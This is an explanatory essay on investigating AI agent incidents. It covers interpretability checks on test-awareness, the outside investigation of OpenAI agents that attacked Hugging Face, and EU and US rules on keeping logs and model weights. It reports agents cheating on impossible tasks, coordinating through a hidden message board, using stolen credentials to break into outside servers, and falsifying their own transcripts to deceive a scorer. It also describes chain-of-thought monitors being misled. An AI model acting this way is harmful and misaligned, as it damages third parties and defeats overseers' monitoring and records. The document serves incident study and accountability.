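Written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought, and the monitors missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads activations would not depend on the wording in the same way, but it would still need testing on such cases.

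OpenAI has said that chains of thought are useful for understanding current reasoning models but may not remain so, and there is some evidence of this in newer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. For such models, a log that contains the full chain of thought may leave out more of what led to the action.

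Researchers have measured the gap directly for one kind of content, the model's recognition that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* summarises results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. The verbalizer detected this recognition in more than 5 per cent of cases on 10 of them, while the model almost never mentioned it on most of them. In simulated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of it in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, mostly without any mention in the text. The same method found signs in seven of about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions, or 0.3 per cent. Those sessions were not tests, so 0.3 per cent is a rough false-positive rate. Anthropic cautions that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake.

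To find out whether this recognition affects behaviour, researchers suppressed three related vectors in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more often with attempts at misuse. Deception and self-preservation changed little. As a control, the researchers built vectors from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These vectors had smaller or insignificant effects.

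An investigator can use the same procedure to check whether a replay looks artificial to the model. If suppressing the test-recognition vectors changes the refund agent's behaviour in re-runs with a simulated manager, but suppressing random vectors doesn't, the simulation has probably distorted the results.

### How such explanations can go wrong

A feature's label may not fit a particular case. The "guilt and shame" feature in the table was active while the model emptied files it had been asked to delete. A bug had left the model without the deletion tool, and its workaround succeeded. The feature might reflect an internal judgement that the workaround was wrong, or it might respond more broadly to apologetic or awkward situations. For the refund agent, an investigator can test the label "claims of authority" on new texts. If the feature is active for any mention of a manager, including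 "I'd like to praise your manager", the label is too narrow.

False positives are easy to produce by searching through many features. When Anthropic scanned transcripts from training, it flagged those in which a chosen feature was more active than in 99 per cent of a comparison set. Each feature should therefore flag about one ordinary transcript in a hundred. If an investigator applied the same rule to 50 independent features,

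1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39,

so about 39 per cent of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one. Anthropic removed groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

Matched harmless transcripts allow a similar check for a single incident. Suppose the shop finds 99 other runs in which the agent handled a refund correctly, with emails of similar length and subject. If the "claims of authority" feature was more active in the incident than in any of those runs, chance alone would produce that result one time in a hundred. This holds only if the investigator picked the feature before comparing the runs. Among 1,000 features, about ten would be most active in the incident by chance, and an investigator looking for an explanation could probably find one with a label that fits.

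The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may produce comments that any reader of the transcript could make. If a description mentions "avoiding detection" next to code that erases itself, it might reflect the model's plan or just what such code usually does. Anthropic regards a concept as solidly supported when it recurs in the descriptions of several tokens, but neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the same error could recur across them. A useful control would be to have the model read an account of another agent taking the same actions. If the descriptions stay the same, they are poor evidence of a plan.

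When tools disagree, investigators also have to avoid accepting only the result that suits them. In the case of the deleted test file, the verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about 10 per cent of tokens, but the SAE showed no feature for it. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but if investigators treat an active feature as support for the grading explanation and blame a missing one on the SAE, no SAE result can count against the explanation. They could test whether the SAE lacks the feature by giving the model texts that are plainly about grading. If no feature responds to those either, the lack of one in the incident is weak evidence against the explanation.

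Even a successful intervention can mislead, because steering may push activations to values that never occur in normal use. Suppressing a real cause may also have no effect if another feature carries the same information, just as the refund agent could rely on either the manager's claim or the memory note. Finding the mechanism that produces an action doesn't necessarily explain how the model acquired it. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview before and after its later training but could not trace the changes in behaviour to particular features, whose effects often changed during training. Searching the training data for key phrases from the bad behaviour worked better in some cases.

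Tests with known answers offer some support for these methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had automated investigators examine a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Investigators with the verbalizer found the root cause more often than those with other tools, sometimes without access to the training data. The verbalizer's measure of test recognition also fell, as it should, when researchers made test prompts more realistic. These results show that the method often produces useful leads, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

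A single incident is a sample of one, even when investigators examine it closely. The internal research model in Anthropic's assessment stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the systems were real. When researchers resampled the run, the model continued the attack in most of the other runs, so its restraint in the logged run may have been luck. Someone who only searched the logged run's activations for what made the model stop could have missed this.

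The camera shop's investigator could guard against this by developing the explanation on one group of incidents and testing it on others. If suppressing "claims of authority" prevents the refund for 18 of 20 new emails that cite a manager, the explanation probably applies to the agent in general. If suppressing it prevents the refund for only 3 of them, the explanation may still be true of the original email, but the shop can't rely on it to prevent the next refund.

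Outsiders can check little of this work when a company keeps its weights private. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI attack, so others can study the model's words and actions. But they can't get the activations without running those tokens through Mythos 5, and Anthropic interprets the activations with its own SAEs and verbalizers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and verbalizers for several open models, so independent investigators can at least test the method on those models.

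## The OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation: logs without the main model

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigated a hacking attack by OpenAI's agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, so they could read what the agents did and the reasons the agents wrote down. But they couldn't replay any decisions by the main model, which had written most of the transcripts, because OpenAI had cut off access to it before they arrived.

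### The incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the internet, and all got their software packages from one internal store.

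According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some found they could leave each other messages in the package store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside researchers' report, estimates that about 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July and posted over 70,000 messages and files.

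Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the computed flags would have earned full marks. The agents instead began looking for information about the scorer, some of them at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

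On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands there, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process the company's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

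### How the investigators got their data

Two of the researchers came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
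5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The other six closely resemble questions in METR's 28 July post on what an outside investigation of a model's tendencies could look like after an incident.

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, the period nearly all the transcripts cover.

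The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had no direct access to the company's systems, but they could request data and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The first agreement allowed for two days, and OpenAI then invited them back twice. The evidence grew considerably over the three visits:

| Visit | Transcripts | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, later about 285 | Unknown |
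| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of the activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of the activity on the message board |

They measured how complete the transcripts were by taking random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, they could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced about a quarter, then supplied a larger set of transcripts. OpenAI had selected the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion, but it selected the larger one with a simple text search for the board's location, which depends much less on judgement about what matters.

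On the third visit, the researchers sampled 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact actions that wrote them and another six to a probable author. If 99 of the 100 sampled messages have an author in the set, the share among all messages is above 95 per cent, with about 95 per cent confidence.

This check works because the board is a record separate from the transcripts. The camera shop could check its logs the same way, by picking refunds at random from the payment company's records and looking for the run that issued each one.

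The larger set also changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the records it was reading.

### The locked model

METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5 per cent to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and says it never intended to release that model.

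By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with this family of models and locked down the weights, though it found one more checkpoint in use on 29 July. It moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began to change the encryption keys. METR quotes OpenAI as saying of the model, "we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access." OpenAI also told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model.

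Without the main model, investigators could not test why one agent joined the attack on outside systems. The agent wrote that attacking them was beyond its task, then gave two reasons for continuing, "task impossible, peers doing it". With the model, an investigator could have resampled the decision with a solvable task, then with the other agents' messages removed, and compared how often the agent joined the attack. Nobody can tell from the transcript alone whether either reason was enough, or whether the agent would have continued without them.

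OpenAI had good reason to take the model out of use, since copies of it had broken into several systems. But a forced replay needs no tools or network access, and even resampling a single decision produces only text, as long as no software runs the commands in it. Decrypting the weights and loading them onto a machine would still create a risk of theft, but using a guarded machine without a network connection would keep that risk small.

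A later replay may still be possible. OpenAI writes that it decides case by case whether to switch models back on, and that doing so requires a restricted environment, monitoring and review. A sealed replay could meet those conditions if OpenAI keeps the checkpoints and the software that ran them.

The investigators did have GPT-5.6 Sol, and the largest batch of transcripts included 122 from that model. They could have re-run some of its decisions to test the same explanations on a second model, but METR describes only methods that analyse existing records. Results for Sol also might not have applied to a model with different training.

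### What the logs could answer

The records reliably show who did what. They include the agents' instructions, which were to use only the specified vulnerability. They also show that the agents cooperated extensively by assigning each other work, exchanging files and following rules for who could change shared resources.

The two reports broadly agree on the timing. METR places the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July and an agent's first command there at about 16:00. OpenAI gives 04:38 and 16:07. This agreement is reassuring, but the reports are not fully independent, since OpenAI drew on METR's work and METR used some of OpenAI's technical timeline. The reports differ on other details. METR mentions two working credentials found on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14.

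The answer about the agents' reasoning is less certain. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. The model labeled 97 agents as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as helping other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely.

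Even correct labels would describe only what the agents wrote, and Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation of its own models' attacks that relied on what the models wrote. In this case, the agents' actions, as well as their statements, support METR's conclusion that the attack was mainly a search for information about the scorer. The agents already had a way to compute their flags, so stolen solutions would have gained them little. Some also gave up their own chance of success in experiments meant to reveal how the scorer worked.

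The logs also show that the agents rarely held back. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

Such counts are not a reliable measure of the model's general tendencies. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, but they all had access to the same board and could react to the same discovery, so they are not 533 independent trials. If no agent had found the credentials, perhaps none of them would have attacked Hugging Face. Estimating how often such an attack would occur would require running the whole group of agents again many times.

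The seventh question, whether the benchmark contributed, is about cause and effect. METR describes a plausible chain in which impossible tasks led agents to search for cheats, the search led them to the package store, and the store led them to each other. OpenAI's figures fit this account. Only 22 per cent of the tasks were unsolved, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

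(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

This strong association has more than one possible explanation. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to use the board the longer they reasoned, and an agent with an unsolvable task has more reason to keep going. The impossibility of the task may itself have led the agent to use the board, or it may only have given the agent more time to find it. An experiment could test these explanations by giving the internal model solvable tasks and letting it run for just as long.

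### What stayed open, and why

Some questions stayed open because the investigators didn't have the model. Others would have stayed open even with full access to the model, because the agreement didn't cover them.

| Question | In the agreed scope? | What an answer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did impossible tasks cause the cheating? | Yes | The internal model, run on solvable tasks |
| Did the agents' written reasons drive their actions? | Yes, as part of question 4 | The internal model, run without the circumstances they cited |
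| Was the behaviour part of a wider pattern? | No | Transcripts from other runs, and the model to measure rates |
| Would the agents have done worse things in other situations? | No | The internal model, run in those situations |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | No | Training data, training transcripts and earlier checkpoints |
| Did OpenAI's safeguards and response work? | No | Internal records and interviews, but no model |

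METR's post of 28 July had included the wider pattern, more severe behaviour and the origin in training. The agreement left out all three.

Evidence in OpenAI's own report suggests that the behaviour wasn't limited to one model or one week. OpenAI's agents left each other notes in the package store as early as May. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator rights over the store. But because they used what earlier agents had left, their conduct doesn't show that the second model would have started such an attack by itself.

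To find the origin of the behaviour, OpenAI reviewed millions of training and testing runs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program it wasn't supposed to see. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reports that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. In one of those runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

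OpenAI believes this communication came from training in which agents used an official tool to work together. The trends are consistent with that, but they can't show which rewards produced which habits. An investigator could test the explanation better by giving each earlier checkpoint the context from just before an agent joined the attack, and seeing at what stage of training joining became common. To test a particular cause, OpenAI would have to train a copy of the model without the suspected tasks, which would cost far more.

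Logs cover only the situations that arose, so the hardest question to answer from them is how much worse the agents might have behaved. OpenAI did test a milder situation, and reports that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall by more than 99% when it runs with the instructions and scaffolding of OpenAI's public products. The report doesn't name the model tested or give the number of runs. One passage attributes the result to the scaffolding for ChatGPT, and another to the scaffolding for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Outsiders can't tell from the report how the internal model would have behaved.

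### Gaps and false entries in the record

The agents ran in isolated containers that sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state. Each reset erased the latest part of the agent's transcript and memory, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages under its name that it had no memory of writing. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some transcripts also stop too early. In the sample of 100 messages, three came from agents whose transcripts had ended between half an hour and three and a half hours earlier.

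A reset interferes less with replaying the agent's decisions than with reconstructing what happened. Because the reset also rolled back the agent's memory, the shortened transcript should still match what the model received afterwards, so a forced replay of its later decisions could be accurate. But nobody can replay what the agent did during the period missing from the transcript.

The transcripts also had no times for single actions, only an approximate start and end. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the rest with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example from a web server's reply, and filled in the actions between two such moments:

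t = t₁ + (k / n)(t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the step in question. If the known times are 10:00 and 10:20 and there are 40 steps, the formula places the tenth step at 10:05. It assumes every step takes the same amount of time. If the fifth step ran a program for 15 minutes, the tenth step actually happened at about 10:16.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours, in about 139,000 cases. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. Known times tend to lie close together, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

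Errors of this size hardly affect an hourly chart of activity, but they can reverse the apparent order of two events, which matters when deciding whether one caused the other. For example, an agent can't have joined the attack because of a message it read afterwards. In one case, an agent seemed to have falsified its records before the board existed. METR thinks that either the estimated time was far off, the transcript was out of order, or the event wasn't a falsification.

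The most unusual defect in the logs is that some records are falsified. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so some developed ways to make a transcript show a command the computer had not run, along with an invented result. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All of these cases were small and obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed some known cases and a careful forgery would be harder to notice. METR found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript.

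OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR, however, found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors read different logs, or if OpenAI meant changes to earlier entries, but neither report settles the matter.

The agents couldn't use the falsification method to receive results that the transcript lacks, so the model received the false result, and a forced replay should include it. A re-run in a restored container would return the genuine result and depart from the log. Neither kind of replay shows by itself which command the computer ran during the incident. To establish that, investigators need records beyond the agent's reach, such as Hugging Face's own server logs.

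The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control over the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed old messages, because it saw only failed attempts to do so and little reason for them to try, but it can't rule this out.

### A participant as analyst

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 in free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and the model's agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

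METR reports several mistakes. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the agent's actions sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved them.

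Ordinary errors might cancel out over many transcripts, but a bias in the agents' favor would make deception and hostile intent look rarer than they were. METR therefore warns that its examples may be too charitable and that it can't rule out deliberate deception by Sol, although it saw no sign of any. This matters most for findings that a behavior, such as trying to mislead people, was rare, because the investigators had little chance of finding cases by hand if Sol overlooked them.

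Critics have asked why the investigators didn't use a model from another developer. OpenAI might have objected to sending its raw chains of thought to a competitor, but running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem. Another check would be to add transcripts with known deception to the set and count how many the analyst reports. If it reported only 12 of 20, readers would have a rough idea of how often it misses deception in the other transcripts.

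### The terms of access

The main objection to OpenAI's terms is that they were too narrow. The agreed period ended on 13 July, so it excluded the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators also couldn't examine how the company responded to earlier warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI, staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board, and advised that the run could continue.

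Critics also object that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted over 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. Some critics say that a report produced on these terms isn't independent at all, because the investigators need the company's goodwill to be invited back. They want investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary.

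METR acknowledges part of this. It writes that it knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. It also negotiated the right to describe the terms of the work and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. In its published statement, METR says that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions apart from what the report points out. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they know what kind of control OpenAI had.

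METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent because OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and made its staff available. The three visits partly support this view. On 3 August, METR asked for broader data but offered to continue with what it had, and OpenAI chose the quicker option. When the tests showed how much was missing, OpenAI provided nearly everything METR asked for in a second proposal. A company that only wanted a favourable report could have stopped after the first visit, when METR had 285 transcripts and had not discovered any falsified records.

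However, OpenAI was generous only with the logs. The additional transcripts made the account of events much more complete, but questions about causes require experiments that transcripts can't provide. The timing made this worse, because OpenAI locked the model away several days before it agreed on the seven questions. A company that expects an outside investigation could instead decide, before it locks a model away, who may run sealed replays on it and under what conditions.

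## What the law requires developers to keep

OpenAI could restrict access to its internal model on its own terms because the outside investigators had only an agreement with the company to rely on. A legal duty to keep evidence would give them something firmer. The European Union and several American states have passed laws on AI records and incidents, and American courts expect people to preserve evidence once they foresee a lawsuit. Most of these rules concern logs or paperwork, and none of the provisions described below expressly requires a developer to keep the weights of a retired model.

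### Who the EU's high-risk rules cover

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The camera shop's refund agent falls into neither group, so the Act's logging rules don't apply to it.

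Suppose instead that an employer screens job applications with an agent it bought from a software firm, and the agent runs on a third company's model, which it reaches through an API. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the software firm is the system's provider because it sells the agent under its own name, and the employer is the deployer. The model's developer holds the weights but is only a supplier to this system.

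The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the duties on logs and documentation from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market before the relevant date remain exempt until their design changes significantly. A firm that has lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling others of the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

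A screening agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the required logs. The wording leaves open whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change of design. If it does, the exemption won't last long for most agents, since developers often replace the underlying model.

### Logs and documentation

High-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and supervise its operation. The article does not give a general list of fields to record. A log with the time of each application, the agent's score and any error messages might satisfy it, but would not contain enough information to replay a decision.

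Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Logs for these systems must record at least when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list is not enough for a replay, because it omits the model's version. It also requires input data only for matches, so an investigator might be unable to examine a case in which the system failed to recognise someone.

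Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 imposes the same minimum on deployers. Six months is a short time in which to detect harm that becomes visible only across many cases. If the employer discovers in a yearly review that the agent rejected older applicants more often, half of the year's logs may be gone.

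Both articles cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The software firm controls the records of its scaffolding, but the model's developer holds much of what a replay needs. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs to comply, and the European Parliament and Council have added fines for breaches. The firm could use this agreement to have the developer keep the tokens and the checkpoint, but the developer could refuse because Article 12 doesn't clearly require either.

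Article 18 sets a longer period for a high-risk system's technical documentation, which providers must keep at the authorities' disposal for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation includes the system's version, the versions of relevant software, the hardware the system should run on and the test reports. An engineer could use these documents to work out what to look for in an archive, but they don't contain the weights.

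The "technical documentation" covered by Article 18 probably does not include the trained model itself. Where the Act's drafters wanted someone to have access to a trained model, they said so explicitly. Annex VII, for example, allows a body that certifies a system to examine the trained model and its relevant parameters as a last resort. Article 18 contains no similar wording.

### Reporting an incident without destroying the evidence

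The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination by the screening agent could qualify.

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The initial report may be incomplete. If a deployer can't reach the provider, the same rules apply to the deployer, according to Article 26 as quoted by the law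 firm Mishcon de Reya.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay. Under Article 73(6), it may not "perform any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it first informs the authorities.

The rule seems to cover repairs as well as experiments, because the same paragraph includes corrective action in the investigation. If the software firm retrained the screening agent or deleted a line from its system prompt, a later test could no longer show how the original system behaved. xAI made this kind of change when it removed the instructions it blamed for Grok's posts, although nothing suggests that Grok was a high-risk system.

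However, the paragraph only requires the provider to inform the authorities, not to get permission or wait for an answer. The authority has seven days after the incident report to take appropriate measures, but a provider could announce a change and overwrite the only copy of the old system the same day. In an emergency, this lets the provider stop a system that is still harming people after sending only a short message. But it gives the authority very little time to ask for a copy.

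The rule also may not cover the period before the provider reports an incident. It applies to investigations "following the reporting" of an incident, and the provider may have up to 15 days to report. Read literally, it would allow the provider to alter the agent on day three and report on day fifteen. An authority might well reject this reading because it would defeat the rule's purpose, but the wording doesn't exclude it. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Commission's draft guidance as prohibiting such changes during the investigation unless the company informs the authorities.

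Routine changes could also destroy the evidence without anyone breaking Article 73. If the model's developer replaces an old model on a date it announced months earlier, it isn't conducting an investigation, and it isn't the provider of the screening agent.

Replay fits the rule well because forced replay, resampling and even steering can all run on a copy, leaving the original system unchanged. A provider that has saved the weights, scaffolding and settings could also argue that repairing the system no longer affects later evaluations, since the original version is still available. Article 73 therefore gives companies a reason to keep a complete copy, but doesn't require them to.

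The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The duty to report these incidents will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the duty's start date as 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus did not change. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and it exempts systems on the market before those rules apply.

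### Orders to retain data

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, a new power that could protect much more than Article 73 does. The AI Office is responsible for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some systems, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts.

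Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can require a company to keep "all data and documents" it considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. It can also order access to the company's AI systems and fine a company that disobeys. Weights are data in the ordinary sense, so an order could plausibly cover a checkpoint and the software that runs it, but neither appears in the text.

An order under this power can't recover a checkpoint that the company has already deleted. The order's purpose must also be to assess compliance, so a company could object if the only reason for keeping a model is that researchers want to know why it acted as it did.

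### General-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, are subject to separate rules. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required them to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission (2025) excludes these reports from its draft guidance on Article 73.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission and companies can choose to sign, sets out the details. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in the reporting template for these models. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving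 the incident.

Ezell and colleagues criticised the third draft of the Code because it called for a "root cause analysis" without explaining how to conduct one or what information to use. The final Code is somewhat more concrete and asks for a description of the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. Signatories keep the information they gather for this purpose for at least five years, and their documentation of the model for ten years after its release.

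This should save the incident's prompts and outputs if the company still has them when it starts to investigate. It doesn't specify token IDs, seeds or server settings, and a company could write the analysis from a transcript without loading the model. The Code is also weaker than a statute. According to the Omnibus, codes of this kind have limited legal effect, and signing one doesn't create a presumption that a company complies with the Act.

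These duties may not apply to models that a company never releases, because the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI says it never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so the EU's rules probably didn't require it to keep anything about that model. But GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, so its part in the attack could fall under the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

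### California and New York

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Unlike the EU's rules, it explicitly takes internal use into account. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority within 24 hours.

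The report can be very short. It has to give the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to attach or keep a transcript. Its main retention rule is that a developer that redacts parts of its published safety documents must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if it does so to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case might qualify, but a company could reasonably dispute that.

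New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A rule in the bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more useful to investigators. It would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep these records for as long as they offered the model and five years afterwards. The final amendments brought the law close to California's. Even the stricter version would not have required developers to keep the model needed to repeat the tests. Other states' requirements may differ, and Illinois' SB 315 needs to be checked separately.

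### When someone expects a lawsuit

American law also has a general duty to preserve evidence, regardless of a system's risk class or its developer's size. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to keep information relevant to the case. Of the duties compared here, only this one could clearly apply to the $900 refund. If the camera shop wrote to the model's provider to claim its money back, both companies would have to stop deleting the relevant logs.

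Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out the penalties for losing electronic information that a party should have preserved. If nobody can restore or replace the information, a judge may order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the information, the judge may tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against that party.

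Whether this duty covers model weights is less certain. Rule 34, which governs requests for evidence, covers data stored in any medium, and that wording includes weights, but their relevance depends on the claim. The archived checkpoint would be the best evidence if the shop said that the model had a fault, but payment records would be enough if the dispute were over whether the refund took place. The provider could also argue that keeping the model would cost too much for a $900 claim.

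In the New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, but the order doesn't settle whether developers must keep model weights. Someone who wants a replay should therefore write to the provider early and list both the logs and everything needed to rebuild the model, so that the provider can't easily claim it didn't know what mattered.

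### Should developers have to keep the weights?

One reason to require developers to keep model weights is that logs alone can show little about the cause of an incident, as in the Hugging Face investigation. It makes little sense to require a company to keep logs for six months but let it delete the model behind them after one month. A company under suspicion also has an incentive to delete the weights, and once they are gone, nobody outside the company can check its account of the cause.

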